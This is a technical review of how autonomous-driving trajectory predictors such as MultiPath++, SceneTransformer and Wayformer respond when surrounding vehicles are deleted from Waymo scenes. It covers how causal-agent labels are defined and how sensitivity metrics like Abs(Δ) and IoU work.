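# How robust trajectory predictors for autonomous driving are to changes in surrounding vehicles

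## How trajectory predictors use surrounding vehicles

A trajectory predictor, or motion forecaster, is a model that forecasts where a road user will be over the next few seconds. In a self-driving car, it usually runs between perception, which detects and tracks the objects around the car, and planning, which chooses the car's own path. Its input is the recent motion of one road user (the target agent), a map, the state of the traffic signals, and the recent motion of other road users nearby (the context agents). Its output is a set of possible trajectories, usually with a probability for each, because whether a driver at a junction intends to turn or go straight cannot be determined from the input. Researchers call such a forecast multimodal and each distinct alternative, such as turning right, a mode.

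Robustness here mostly concerns the context agents. Removing a parked car on a side street from the input should not change the forecast for a driver who never had to react to it, but removing a pedestrian in front of that driver should. Experiments can test whether existing models behave this way, but the results are hard to interpret without knowing how the models use context agents to make forecasts.

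Trajectory predictors take context agents as input because road users react to each other. For example, a car may wait for a pedestrian to clear the crosswalk before turning, or pull out only once an oncoming car has slowed to turn off. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) measured how much this information helps in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*. They trained a simple recurrent network to forecast vehicles eight seconds ahead and measured its error by minADE, the average distance between the true path and the closest of its six forecasts. With only the target's own past as input, the error was 2.63 m. Adding a module for interactions between agents cut it to 1.67 m. Adding the map instead cut it to 1.54 m, and adding both cut it to 1.36 m.

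Context agents reduced the prediction error by almost a metre for a network without a map, but by only 18 cm for one with a map. This is probably because the tracks of other cars also show where the lanes run, which the map already contains. A car can therefore help a model predict the target's path without influencing the target's driver, which is a problem for anyone who wants the model to ignore such cars.

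### One scene, from recording to forecast

Those figures come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection from Alphabet's self-driving car company. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) used the same dataset to test how removing vehicles affects a forecast. The dataset holds about 104,000 segments of 20 seconds each, from 1,750 km of road in six US cities. Ettinger and colleagues selected the segments from a far larger collection of driving data by searching for merges, lane changes, unprotected turns and encounters with pedestrians and cyclists, so the dataset favours situations in which road users must respond to one another. Many scenes are also crowded, with more than 32 agents in 46% of them and more than 64 in 11%.

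Each segment is split into overlapping 9.1-second examples, sampled at ten steps a second. Each example has 91 steps: ten in the past, one for the present and 80 in the future. A model receives about one second of history and has to forecast up to eight seconds ahead.

Each example gives the position and size of a three-dimensional box around every tracked object at every step, along with the object's heading and velocity. A validity flag marks whether a measurement exists at that step, since a truck may hide a cyclist for half a second. Roelofs and colleagues delete an agent by marking it invalid at every step, after checking that each model's code ignores invalid states. The map consists of chains of short line segments for lane centres, lane boundaries, road edges and crosswalks, and the signal data link each light to the lanes it controls.

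The tracks are cleaner than those a car could produce while driving. Ettinger and colleagues made them after recording, with an automatic labelling system that uses data from before and after each moment and doesn't have to run in real time. When compared with human labellers, the system made errors of about the same size. Predictors trained on these tracks therefore encounter less noise in training than they would on the road.

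The next steps are common to most predictors. An encoder turns each track and each piece of map into a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. An interaction stage then lets these vectors modify one another, so that the target's vector comes to depend on the context agents. Finally a decoder turns the result into K trajectories, each with a position for every future step, and attaches a probability to each. In the Waymo benchmark K is six. MultiPath++ and Wayformer, two of the three models that Roelofs and colleagues tested, also put a margin of uncertainty around each position. Their full output is a mixture of Gaussian distributions:

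$$p(s)=\sum_{k} p_k \prod_{t} \mathcal{N}(s_t;\ \mu_t^k,\ \Sigma_t^k)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of mode k, $\mu_t^k$ is its position at time t, and $\Sigma_t^k$ describes the spread around that position.

Each recording shows only one future, so the training procedure for all three models finds the mode closest to the true path and adjusts only that mode's positions. If one of the six predicted trajectories is good, the other five can be poor without increasing this part of the loss. A separate loss term trains the model to predict which mode should have the high probability.

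In the deletion tests, the target agent is the autonomous vehicle (AV) that recorded the scene, although a car in service has little need to forecast itself. Roelofs and colleagues chose the AV because they wanted people to judge which agents mattered to the driver, and they had camera and lidar views only from the AV.

### Where context agents enter the three models

Varadarajan, Hefny and colleagues (2021), in *MultiPath++*, encode motion with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and keep a running summary. The model puts the target at the origin, facing east, and re-expresses everything else relative to it. A recurrent network (of the type called LSTM) then condenses each neighbour's past into one vector. Every neighbouring agent goes in, so the model needs a way to merge any number of vectors, in no particular order. Its method is context gating. Write $s_i$ for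 the vector of neighbour i, and c for a context vector that holds the target's own history and the AV's position and motion relative to the target. One gating block computes

$$s_i' = \mathrm{MLP}_1(s_i)\odot \mathrm{MLP}_2(c), \qquad c' = \mathrm{Pool}(s_1',\dots,s_n')$$

where each MLP is a small neural network, ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element, and Pool takes the largest value (or the average) in each position. Several blocks follow one another, and in the end a single vector stands for all the neighbours together.

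Pooling the neighbours into one vector takes less computation than comparing every element of the scene with every other, and Varadarajan and colleagues present it as an approximation to that comparison. However, everything about the neighbours has to fit in that vector. In a block that pools by maximum, a neighbour changes the result at each position where it has the largest value. Only training can keep a distant parked car from having one of these values, because nothing in the design does. The decoder joins the neighbours' vector to one for the target's history and one for the 128 nearest pieces of road. It applies the combination to a set of learned starting points, or anchors, and each anchor becomes one mode.

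*Scene Transformer* (Ngiam, Caine et al., 2021) uses attention instead. An attention layer updates each element of the input with a weighted average over other elements. The weight that element i puts on element j is proportional to $\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})$, where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors of length $d$ that the layer computes from the two elements. Scene Transformer stores the scene as a grid of agents by time steps, up to 128 by 91. It alternates between layers that apply attention across time steps for a single agent and layers that apply it across agents at a single time step. This factorised attention takes much less computation than attention over the whole grid at once.

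Context agents affect SceneTransformer's predictions through the layers that attend across agents. The published model has seven of these layers, five in the encoder and two in the decoder. The attention weights in each layer are positive and sum to one, so even an irrelevant agent always gets some weight, and deleting it redistributes that weight among the remaining agents. However, Ngiam and colleagues trained the model with some deletions. To reduce overfitting, they randomly dropped agents that the model did not have to predict, each with probability 0.1.

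SceneTransformer also uses one coordinate frame for the entire scene, which lets it forecast every agent in a single pass. Roelofs and colleagues classify this frame as global and those of the other two models as target-centred. On Waymo data, however, the published SceneTransformer model places the origin at the AV. If the tested version did the same, both kinds of frame had the same origin with the AV as the target, and they differed less than the labels suggest.

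*Wayformer* (Nayakanti, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2022) combines attention with a target-centred frame. Its distinguishing feature is early fusion. A simple projection converts agent states, map segments and signal states to vectors of equal length, and one attention encoder processes them all together. In the more common late fusion, each kind of input has its own encoder, and only the decoder combines the results. Early fusion lets context agents and lanes influence each other's encoding from the first layer.

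Wayformer takes only the nearest context agents, up to 64. With 11 time steps each, they can supply 704 input elements, not counting the map. To save time, the first layer of the benchmark version compresses the whole input into 192 vectors. Nayakanti and colleagues describe the nearest agents as the ones that influence the target. This is a working assumption, since a nearby car may be parked and a distant one may be running a red light. In the most crowded scenes, where the cap applies, deleting a nearby agent could admit a more distant one that the model would not otherwise have received, depending on when the code applies the validity flag.

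The table compares the tested versions. The published errors are the ones Nayakanti and colleagues list for the Waymo benchmark, and the last column gives the errors Roelofs and colleagues measured on unaltered scenes with the AV as the target.

| Model | Parameters, tested version | Coordinates | How context agents enter | Published minADE | minADE in the deletion tests, unaltered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
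| MultiPath++ | 125 million | target-centred | one recurrent vector per neighbour, merged by context gating | 0.556 m | 0.376 m |
| SceneTransformer | 15 million | global | attention across agents at each time step | 0.612 m | 0.250 m |
| Wayformer | 42 million | target-centred | nearest agents share one attention encoder with map and signals | 0.545 m | 0.393 m |

The order reverses between the last two columns. SceneTransformer, the least accurate of the three on the benchmark and by far the smallest here, did best when the only target was the AV. The models also differ between the columns. The benchmark entries for MultiPath++ and Wayformer are ensembles, which merge the outputs of several predictors, whereas Roelofs and colleagues used single models. They trained most of these to forecast the AV alone, but also trained versions of MultiPath++ and SceneTransformer on all agents. A result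 for Wayformer in these tests comes from one trained network and may not hold for the leaderboard entry of the same name.

### Marginal and joint prediction

A marginal prediction covers one road user, while a joint prediction covers several together, so that each alternative future describes compatible movements for all of them. For example, two cars may reach a junction together, where each can go or wait. Two marginal predictions can both give "go" the highest probability, even though the cars would collide if both went. In a joint prediction, the first car goes and the second waits in one future, and the reverse happens in another.

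Marginal and joint predictors differ in their output. A marginal predictor still takes in the past motion of the context agents, and all three models can work this way. SceneTransformer can make either kind of prediction with a small change to the loss. During training, it predicts several futures for several agents, and an error is computed for each agent in each future. The marginal version picks the future with the lowest error for each agent separately, while the joint version adds up each future's errors across agents and picks the one with the lowest total for the whole scene.

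The joint version is more accurate than the marginal version on whole scenes but less accurate on individual vehicles. On the part of the benchmark with pairs of interacting vehicles, Ngiam and colleagues found a scene-level error of 1.76 m for the joint version and 2.08 m for marginal forecasts combined afterward. When vehicles were scored one at a time, three seconds ahead, the joint version had an error of 0.42 m and the marginal version 0.33 m.

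### Measuring accuracy

Most of the robustness literature starts from ordinary accuracy scores and asks how they move when the scene changes. The commonest is minADE. For one target with true positions $\hat{s}_t$ and forecasts $s_t^k$, it is

$$\mathrm{minADE}=\min_{k}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{s}_t-s_t^k\rVert$$

Suppose a car drives straight ahead at 10 m/s, and its true positions at one-second intervals, in metres, are (10, 0), (20, 0) and (30, 0). The model returns two modes. Mode A, with probability 0.3, goes straight but slightly too slowly, through (9.5, 0), (19, 0) and (28.5, 0). Its errors are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m, which average 1.0 m. Mode B, with probability 0.7, turns right, through (10, 0), (17, −4) and (22, −15). Its errors are 0, 5 and 17 m, which average about 7.3 m. The minADE is the smaller average, 1.0 m.

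minADE does not depend on the probabilities, so the model scored well even though it gave the wrong manoeuvre more than twice the probability of the right one. If some change to the scene makes the model replace mode A with another right turn much like mode B, minADE rises from 1 m to about 7 m, although the model's most probable trajectory has not moved. Large changes in minADE can come from losing a mode in this way, and small ones from a slight bend in a trajectory that was already the closest.

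The other scores measure what minADE leaves out. minFDE is calculated the same way but only for the final position, so here it is 1.5 m. The miss rate is the share of cases in which no mode comes close enough to the true position. For fast vehicles, Ettinger and colleagues allow an error of 2 m along the direction of travel and 1 m sideways at three seconds, rising to 6 m and 3 m at eight seconds. They reduce these limits by up to half for slow vehicles. Mode A lies 1.5 m behind the true position, within the limit of about 1.9 m for a car at this speed, so the example is not a miss.

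Mean average precision (mAP) is the score that uses the probabilities, and higher is better. It counts at most one forecast per target as correct and treats the rest as false alarms, which lower the score more when the model gave them a high probability. The score is averaged over eight kinds of path, including straight, left turn, U-turn and stationary, so that rare kinds count as much as common ones. The high-probability right turn in the example would score badly on mAP. The overlap rate uses only the most probable trajectory and measures how often the target's box, moved along it, would run into another road user who was visible when the forecast began. In the example, that trajectory is mode B, and a car waiting in the side street could be enough to cause an overlap.

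Ettinger and colleagues warn that minADE improves as a model gets more guesses, regardless of how good its probabilities are, so comparisons need the same number of guesses, K. Roelofs and colleagues use K = 6 and average minADE over horizons of three, five and eight seconds. These horizons differ greatly in difficulty. SceneTransformer's published error for vehicles on the validation data is 0.33 m at three seconds and 1.17 m at eight. Roelofs and colleagues' main sensitivity measure, Abs(Δ), compares each scene's average before and after a change.

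### Later designs

MultiPath++, SceneTransformer and Wayformer date from 2021 and 2022, and the field has moved past them. *MotionLM* (2023) treats the forecasting of several agents as language modelling and generates their motion piece by piece, roughly as a chatbot generates words. *Words in Motion* (2024) studies Wayformer and two newer models, RedMotion and HPTR. RedMotion restricts attention to local stretches of the input and removes redundancy to save memory. HPTR describes scene elements by their pairwise relative positions and limits attention to near neighbours. *LANet* (2025), a predictor that explicitly uses lane boundaries, cites MultiPath++, SceneTransformer and Wayformer as prior work, along with Motion Transformer, HiVT, GANet and BANet.

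RedMotion and HPTR still feed other agents' tracks through attention layers, so an irrelevant car can still affect their forecasts. HPTR's restriction to near neighbours should reduce the influence of distant cars. Only tests on the newer models can show how much their designs change the size of the effect.

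## Which surrounding vehicles influence a driver

To test whether a predictor ignores irrelevant vehicles, researchers must first decide which vehicles are irrelevant. Roelofs and colleagues had people watch recorded drives and label the agents that mattered to the driver. In *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, Liu, Rahimi and colleagues (2023) instead simulated a scene with and without an agent and measured how far the target's path moved. Both methods would treat a car parked three streets away as irrelevant, but they can disagree about ordinary situations, such as a queue at a junction. This matters because the main deletion test removes every agent that the labellers did not pick.

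### Two definitions of influence

Roelofs and colleagues told their labellers to mark as causal any agent whose presence or likely actions would change how a human drives, even slightly. Waymo lists the labels alongside its dataset and describes them in nearly the same words.

The counterfactual definition treats influence as a distance. Let $y_t$ be the target's true position at time t, and $y_t^{R}$ the position it would have had if a set of agents R had been absent. Liu and colleagues define the causal effect of R as the average distance between the two paths:

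$$\mathcal{E}_R=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\lVert y_t-y_t^{R}\rVert$$

Suppose a car slows for a pedestrian and is 9, 16 and 20 m along the road after one, two and three seconds. Without the pedestrian, it would have reached 10, 20 and 30 m. The gaps are 1, 4 and 10 m, and the pedestrian's causal effect is their average, 5 m.

A driver who watches a cyclist and moves a foot to the brake has changed behaviour, so a labeller could fairly call the cyclist causal, even if the car's path stays the same and the cyclist has no causal effect on it. The labellers also had to imagine a human driver, but the models forecast the path of an AV, which may react to different things.

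Roelofs and colleagues, who built the CausalAgents benchmark from the labels, give two further definitions. Their paper defines a non-causal agent as one whose deletion leaves the target's true path unchanged, which is the counterfactual definition for a single agent. Their label file uses a much broader definition, describing a causal agent as one whose modification changes the AV's path. Almost any nearby car would meet it, since moving that car into the AV's lane would change the AV's path. The labellers' instructions mention only an agent's presence and likely actions, so the labels are best read as judgements about those.

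The deletion tests also need a condition on the change to the scene. Write X for the scene, ΔX for the change, Y for the AV's true path, and f for the true relationship between a scene and the path that the AV takes in it. Roelofs and colleagues call ΔX a non-causal perturbation if

$$f(X+\Delta X)=f(X)=Y$$

A robust predictor should give the same forecast before and after any such change. Nobody can compute f, which stands for what the driver would really have done. f also returns a single path, although Roelofs and colleagues accept that the recorded path may be only one of several correct ways to drive. ΔX includes everything that changes at once, so if a test deletes 35 cars, the condition has to hold for deleting all 35 together. Judging each car separately doesn't guarantee that.

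### Influence and usefulness

Some researchers use "causal" in a predictive sense, to describe agents whose tracks help forecast the target's motion. *Curb Your Attention* (Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues, 2024) builds on Granger causality. One time series Granger-causes another if its past gives statistically significant information about the other's future that the other's own past does not. Researchers can estimate this from recordings, without labels or counterfactual scenes.

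However, a car can pass this test without influencing anyone. Ahmadi and colleagues describe two cars whose tracks are highly correlated until they reach an intersection, where one turns left. A predictor that relied on the correlation would expect the turning car to keep following the other, and an AV that used the forecast could collide with it. But if such pairs usually stay together in the recordings, the other car's track improves the average forecast, so it can Granger-cause the turning car's motion. Ahmadi and colleagues also design their model to favour few links between agents. That helps, but the few neighbours it keeps can still include a car that improves the forecast without influencing the driver.

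The same ambiguity affects how people describe the Waymo labels. *Contextual Reliability* (2023) presents them as showing which agents give spurious or robust information about the AV's path, but Roelofs and colleagues asked the labellers about influence. A parked car that only shows where the lane runs gives information about the path without influencing the driver.

In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) compared the causal labels with each agent's effect on the forecast error of MTR, a transformer-based predictor. Across five training runs, they estimated a Shapley value for each agent, the average change in error from adding that agent over all possible subsets of the other agents. Agents labeled causal were only slightly more likely than chance to reduce the error, and many increased it. The results for non-causal agents looked like chance.

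Jost and colleagues attribute the weak match to the models, and they are probably mostly right. They call the labels subjective, and errors in them could also weaken the match. But labelling errors can't explain why the agents that helped varied between training runs.

### How people labelled the Waymo scenes

The labellers worked on the validation part of the Waymo data, which is not normally used to train the models. They watched whole 20-second segments rather than the overlapping 9.1-second examples that a predictor receives. This avoided labelling nearly the same scene several times and let them see more of what happened next. It also made the labels more inclusive, because an agent that matters only in the eighteenth second counts as causal for the whole segment, including an example that covers the first nine seconds.

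Labellers used a web page that showed the AV and its surroundings in 3D. Roelofs and colleagues asked them to identify the causal agents rather than the irrelevant ones, because causal agents are usually fewer and tend to be closer to the AV. The instructions included example scenes with causal agents circled in green and some of the non-causal agents circled in red.

Five people labelled each scene, and an agent counted as causal if any one of them marked it. Labellers were also told to include an agent when in doubt. This leniency is deliberate because missing a causal agent harms the test more than including an irrelevant one. If a labeller wrongly marks a car as causal, the car stays in the scene and the test becomes slightly milder. If all five miss a car that mattered, the test deletes it, and the recorded path may no longer be the right answer.

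Pooling the votes works well against oversights. If each labeller independently notices an influence half the time, all five will miss it in about 3% of cases. Pooling helps much less when an influence is hard for everyone to see, because the labellers then tend to miss it together.

On average, the labellers marked 13% of the agents in a scene as causal, and fewer than 30% in 93% of scenes. In a scene with 40 agents, about five would be causal and the main test would delete the other 35. Causal agents were 28.4 m from the AV on average, compared with 49.4 m for all agents. Cyclists were the most likely to be causal, followed by vehicles and then pedestrians. Roelofs and colleagues suggest this is because cyclists share the road with the AV but don't keep to the road's boundaries as cars do, while many cars are parked and many pedestrians are on the pavement.

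Most causal agents received all five votes, but 24% received only one. Without those, the share of causal agents would fall from 13% to roughly 10%. Some of the single votes must be doubtful cases, which the instructions encouraged labellers to include. Others may be real influences that four labellers overlooked, and if that happened often, some agents that mattered probably received no votes. The vote counts alone can't distinguish these explanations. The released file lists each labeller's choices separately, so other researchers can check whether a stricter rule changes their results. It also contains a few entries that match no agent, because labellers typed the identification numbers by hand.

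### Cases where the definitions disagree

If the AV is driving behind a queue of five cars and the lead car brakes, the braking passes back along the queue until the AV has to slow down too. Roelofs and colleagues would expect a labeller to mark only the car directly in front of the AV as causal. The lead car would then be labelled non-causal, even though without it no car would have braked and the AV would have taken a different path.

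This can spoil a deletion test, depending on when the lead car brakes, because the predictor receives only about one second of history. If the whole queue is already slowing during that second, the lead car's track adds little, because the car directly in front of the AV is slowing too. If the lead car has only just braked, its track may be the only sign that the AV will soon have to slow. A predictor that changes its forecast when that track is deleted is then correct, but the test would count the change as a fault.

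Two pedestrians standing in the AV's way cause the opposite problem. If either one left, the AV would still have to wait for the other, so each has a causal effect of zero, even though together they have a large one. Roelofs and colleagues raise this case against earlier work that measured an agent's importance by comparing a simulated planner's output with and without it. They prefer human judgement, and most people would surely mark both pedestrians as causal. But the instructions say that an agent is non-causal if the driver would drive the same without it, which, read literally, makes both pedestrians non-causal.

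A Shapley value would sensibly give each of the two pedestrians half the effect. Whichever is added first stops the car and the other changes nothing, and the Shapley value averages over both orders. Jost and colleagues apply the method to a model's error, however. Applying it to the driver would require knowing the path the driver would have taken with every possible subset of agents, which no recording contains.

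A parked car that hides a side road is also hard to label. A careful driver slows down a little in case something comes out, so the car clearly influences the driver and a labeller should mark it. But its causal effect may be only a few tens of centimetres, and whether that is enough depends on the threshold. Deleting the car is also ambiguous. On a real street, removing it would let the driver see whether the side road is empty, but in the data it only removes one box from the input, and any vehicle that the sensors could not see behind it stays missing. Roelofs and colleagues warn that stationary agents can be causal.

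Suppose a driver is stuck behind a slow lorry, with a steady stream of cars in the next lane. Removing any one of those cars would still leave too small a gap for the driver to change lanes, but if all of them were removed, the driver would overtake. A labeller who considers the cars one by one could reasonably leave them all unmarked. The test would then delete the whole stream but still treat the path behind the lorry as correct.

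### The objection to deleting whole groups

Liu and colleagues make two objections to CausalAgents, both illustrated by the cases above. They argue that the labels leave out indirect influence, such as a cyclist who affects the target only through a bus. They also argue that the labels describe agents one at a time, while the test removes them as a group. A model can then look fragile because its prediction changes, even when the target's true path would have changed too. Rahimi, Luan and colleagues presented a revised version of the paper at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2025.

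Liu and colleagues' objection about indirect influence is fair but a little too strong. They say that the labelling rule completely overlooks such cases, but the instructions cover influence of any kind and do not forbid marking the lead car of a queue. Roelofs and colleagues did not expect labellers to trace such chains of influence, but if even one labeller had done so and marked the lead car, it would have stayed in the scene. How often this happened is unknown.

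Nobody can replay a real street scene with one car missing, so Liu and colleagues used a simulator called ORCA (Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance). In ORCA, each agent heads for its goal and adjusts its velocity to avoid collisions, assuming that the others will adjust theirs too. Liu and colleagues changed the simulator so that agents react only to neighbours that are close and within a 210-degree field of view, with some memory of those they saw earlier. They also made certain agents follow others, because a crowded scene would otherwise contain few irrelevant agents.

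The simulator has no randomness, so any difference between a run with an agent and a run without it comes from that agent. Liu and colleagues removed one agent at a time, computed its causal effect and sorted the agents into three categories, using distance thresholds that are presumably in metres.

| Category | Causal effect | Visible to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Non-causal | below 0.02 | either way |
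| Directly causal | above 0.1 | in at least one time step |
| Indirectly causal | above 0.1 | never |

Agents with an effect between 0.02 and 0.1 are not classed as directly causal, indirectly causal or non-causal. The standard scenes, 20,000 for training and 2,000 for testing, show pedestrians crossing an open area. They have about twelve agents on average, of whom 8.35 are directly causal, 0.48 indirectly causal and 1.31 non-causal. A more crowded test set has about 29 agents per scene, with an average of 12.27 directly causal, 2.55 indirectly causal and 9.47 non-causal.

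By these counts, indirectly causal agents make up about 5% of all causal agents in the standard scenes and 17% in the crowded ones. The true share is probably higher, because an agent that the target can see for a single step counts as directly causal even if its whole effect passed through another agent.

Liu and colleagues then removed all the non-causal agents in a scene together. Even in scenes with only two or three such agents, the target often changed its behaviour. Small effects adding up would not explain a large change, because three agents with effects below 0.02 could shift the path by at most 0.06, which is still under the threshold for a causal agent. A larger shift would mean that the presence of some agents had hidden the effect of removing others, as with the two pedestrians.

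### How far the simulations apply to roads

Roelofs and colleagues deliberately made the CausalAgents labels over-inclusive, which answers part of the objection. If several agents visibly block the same path, at least one of the five labellers will probably mark each of them, so they all stay in the scene. Over-inclusive labelling helps less with the stream of cars beside the lorry, where no single car stands out, and it does little to capture influence that travels down a long queue.

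Roelofs and colleagues also ran a milder test that deletes only as many non-causal agents as the scene has causal ones. In the scene with 40 agents, it would remove about five of the 35 non-causal agents. That is still more than two or three, but about 30 remain, so in most cases the scene still has an agent with a similar role to each one removed.

Group effects also seem unusually easy to produce in the simulated scenes, which contain pedestrians in open space rather than cars on roads. A pedestrian can pass an obstacle on either side, and a small change nearby may change which side it picks. A car usually has to stay in its lane, so most of its neighbours can affect only its speed. The simulated pedestrians also react to far more of their neighbours. Around 70% of the agents in the standard scenes are causal, compared with 13% in the Waymo labels. Part of that gap comes from the low threshold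 of 0.1, since many labellers would not notice a change that small in a car's path.

Cars in a single lane, however, can't go around each other, so braking can pass through a long line of them, which has no close equivalent in ORCA's open area. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that restricting the field of view may produce unnatural paths, and they suggest using more advanced simulators next. They also leave a full study of group effects to future work, since their annotations cover one agent at a time.

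The simulations therefore show that deleting a group of individually harmless agents can change the true path, but they do not estimate how often this happens in the Waymo scenes. It is probably most common in dense traffic, where drivers match the speed of the cars around them. If a test deletes 35 of 40 cars, a real driver might well go faster on the emptier road. CausalAgents still scores the new forecast against the path the AV took in the original traffic, because that is the only path in the recording.

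## What the sensitivity measures measure

An experimenter who deletes 35 of the 40 cars around a driver may want to know whether the forecast changed, whether it became less accurate, or whether it changed when it should have stayed the same. The answers can differ. A forecast can change and become more accurate, for example because the deleted cars had been making the model's forecast worse. It can also be right to change, because the driver would have taken another path without those cars.

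*TrajPAC* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) formally separates accuracy from stability when the past positions of a pedestrian and the pedestrian's neighbours shift slightly. A predictor has label robustness if, after any shift up to a chosen size, every trajectory it outputs stays within a distance s of the true path. It has pure robustness if, after any such shift, every trajectory it outputs lies within s of some trajectory in its original forecast. Pure robustness doesn't involve the true path, so researchers can check it even when that path wasn't recorded.

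Both definitions work poorly for multimodal forecasts. A predictor that reasonably predicts both a turn and a straight path can fail label robustness on an unaltered scene, because the driver took only one of them. Pure robustness can be too lenient. If the same predictor drops the straight path after a shift, it still passes, because the remaining turn has a close match in the original forecast.

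Neither definition determines whether the forecast should have changed. It is reasonable to assume that shifting a vehicle by a few centimetres leaves the true future unchanged, but checking whether the same holds when a vehicle is deleted requires labels or simulations. The table lists the main measures by the question each is used to answer.

| Measure | What it compares | Question it answers |
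|---|---|---|
| Change in mean minADE | average error before and after | Did the forecasts get worse overall? |
| Abs(Δ) | error before and after, scene by scene | Did the forecast change, as far as its error shows? |
| IoU | the ground that the two forecasts cover | Did the forecast change? |
| Trajectory-set minADE | the closest pair of trajectories, one from each forecast | Did the whole forecast change, or did some of it survive? |
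| Wasserstein distance | all the trajectories in the two forecasts | Did the forecast change? |
| Average causal error (ACE) | the size of the change in the forecast and in the true path | Did the forecast change by the right amount? |

### Abs(Δ) and its relative form

The obvious approach is to compare the mean minADE before and after a deletion. Roelofs and colleagues found that this misses much of the effect. When they deleted all non-causal agents, the error of MultiPath++ fell in 43% of scenes, and these falls cancelled most of the rises elsewhere. They therefore took the absolute change in each scene before averaging. If $e_i$ is the minADE in scene i and $e_i'$ is the minADE after the change, then over n scenes

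$$\mathrm{Abs}(\Delta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert e_i'-e_i\rvert$$

Suppose a test has two scenes, with errors of 0.3 and 0.5 m. After a deletion, the errors are 0.5 and 0.3 m. The mean is still 0.4 m, so the predictor is as accurate on average as before. But each scene's error has changed by 0.2 m, so Abs(Δ) is 0.2 m. The relative form divides this by the original mean and gives 50%.

Deleting non-causal agents raised the mean errors of the models Roelofs and colleagues tested by only 2–8%, so their headline result, a relative Abs(Δ) of 25–38%, is not a loss of accuracy of that size. Abs(Δ) is the sum of the rises and falls in error, while the change in the mean is the rises minus the falls. For MultiPath++, Abs(Δ) was 0.141 m and the mean rose by 0.019 m, so the rises must have contributed about 0.080 m and the falls about 0.061 m, averaged over all scenes.

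Counting decreases in error still makes sense, because a model whose error drops when an irrelevant parked car is removed was using that car badly. Abs(Δ) therefore measures instability, and judging accuracy also requires the change in mean error.

The relative form also depends on the predictor's original error, so the same absolute change gives a less accurate predictor a lower percentage. The version of MultiPath++ trained on all agents had the largest Abs(Δ) of the six models in the main test but the smallest relative figure, because its original error was 0.9 m. Jost and colleagues, who still used the measure in 2026, report only the relative form for their deletion tests, so their percentages alone do not show how many centimetres the errors changed by.

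An average also hides how the changes are spread across scenes. Over 100 scenes, an Abs(Δ) of 0.14 m could mean a change of 14 cm in every scene, or 7 m in two scenes and none in the other 98. The second case is much more worrying for a self-driving car. Roelofs and colleagues' results look more like the second case, since most scenes changed by 0.1 m or less and a few by as much as 8 m. Perhaps for this reason, they report the standard deviation next to each average, which helps distinguish the two cases.

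### How much a small Abs(Δ) can hide

Only the nearest trajectory counts towards minADE, so those further away can change without affecting it. The Hausdorff distance H can help show how much change minADE misses. Let F and F′ be the sets of trajectories before and after the change, and let d(a, b) be the average distance between two trajectories over a fixed horizon. H is the largest distance, measured by d, from any trajectory in either set to the nearest trajectory in the other.

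The change in minADE can never exceed H. Let s be the trajectory in F that is closest to the true path y. By the definition of H, some trajectory s′ in F′ lies within H of s. Going from y to s′ by way of s can't be shorter than going directly, so

$$\mathrm{minADE}(F')\le d(y,s')\le d(y,s)+d(s,s')\le \mathrm{minADE}(F)+H$$

Swapping F and F′ gives the same limit on how far minADE can fall. Roelofs and colleagues average minADE over three horizons, so their limit is the average of the three Hausdorff distances.

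A large Abs(Δ) therefore proves that the forecasts changed substantially, but they can also change when Abs(Δ) is small. In the earlier example, the driver goes straight, mode A is a straight path and mode B is a right turn. If a deletion replaces the right turn with its mirror image, a left turn, the Hausdorff distance is 7.1 m, but minADE stays at 1.0 m because mode A is still the closest to the true path.

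If a second copy of the right turn replaces mode A instead, the Hausdorff distance is again 7.1 m, but minADE rises by 6.3 m. Only this second replacement raises minADE, because the driver happened to go straight.

### Comparing the forecasts directly

Roelofs and colleagues added two measures that compare the forecasts with each other, because the recorded path might be only one of several correct ones.

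IoU, short for intersection over union, compares the ground that the forecasts cover. Roelofs and colleagues use a grid of 0.5 m squares and mark every cell that any of a forecast's six trajectories passes through. They first resample the trajectories at 100 points per second so that fast cars don't skip cells. IoU is the number of cells that both forecasts occupy, divided by the number that either occupies. If each forecast covers 100 cells and they share 60, the IoU is 60/140, or 0.43. IoU ranges from 0, when the forecasts don't overlap, to 1, when they cover the same ground.

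The IoU would detect the swap from a right turn to a left turn, but by design it doesn't account for probability or speed. If one forecast has a car covering 40 m at a steady 5 m/s, and another has it driving the same 40 m at 10 m/s and then waiting for four seconds, the IoU is 1. Yet the predicted positions are 10 m apart on average over the eight seconds, and in the second forecast the car reaches a crosswalk 20 m ahead two seconds sooner.

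The grid also makes IoU a poor guide to the size of a change. A forecast that shifts half a metre sideways on a straight road may share no cells with the original and get an IoU of 0, the same score as a forecast that moves to a different street.

The second measure, trajectory-set minADE, takes every pair made of one original and one new trajectory and keeps the smallest distance:

$$\mathrm{TS\_minADE}=\min_{i,j}\ d(s^i,\ s'^{\,j})$$

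Two forecasts of six trajectories each give 36 pairs, and the measure is zero if the trajectories in any pair coincide. A predictor could therefore keep one trajectory, replace the other five and still score zero. The score is zero in both versions of the example above, including the one in which minADE rose by 6.3 m, because one of the two original trajectories remains each time. A high value means that every trajectory moved, but a low value means only that at least one new trajectory is close to an original one.

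The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of models. Among the three models trained to forecast only the AV, SceneTransformer had the smallest Abs(Δ) after non-causal agents were deleted but the largest trajectory-set minADE. This may be because all its trajectories moved a little, while fewer of its changes affected the distance to the true path.

Roelofs and colleagues mention the earth mover's distance as a more complicated alternative. *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* (Spieker, Belmecheri and colleagues, 2024) uses it under the name Wasserstein distance. It pairs each trajectory in one forecast with a trajectory in the other, choosing the pairs that minimize the total distance. Because every trajectory is paired, one unchanged mode can't bring the score down to zero on its own.

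One study tested YNet, a pedestrian predictor that draws 20 random trajectories for each forecast, by mirroring each scene and checking whether the forecast was mirrored too. The correct response is known in advance, so the test doesn't require judging whether the forecast should have changed. It suits pedestrians better than cars, because mirroring a road puts its traffic on the wrong side.

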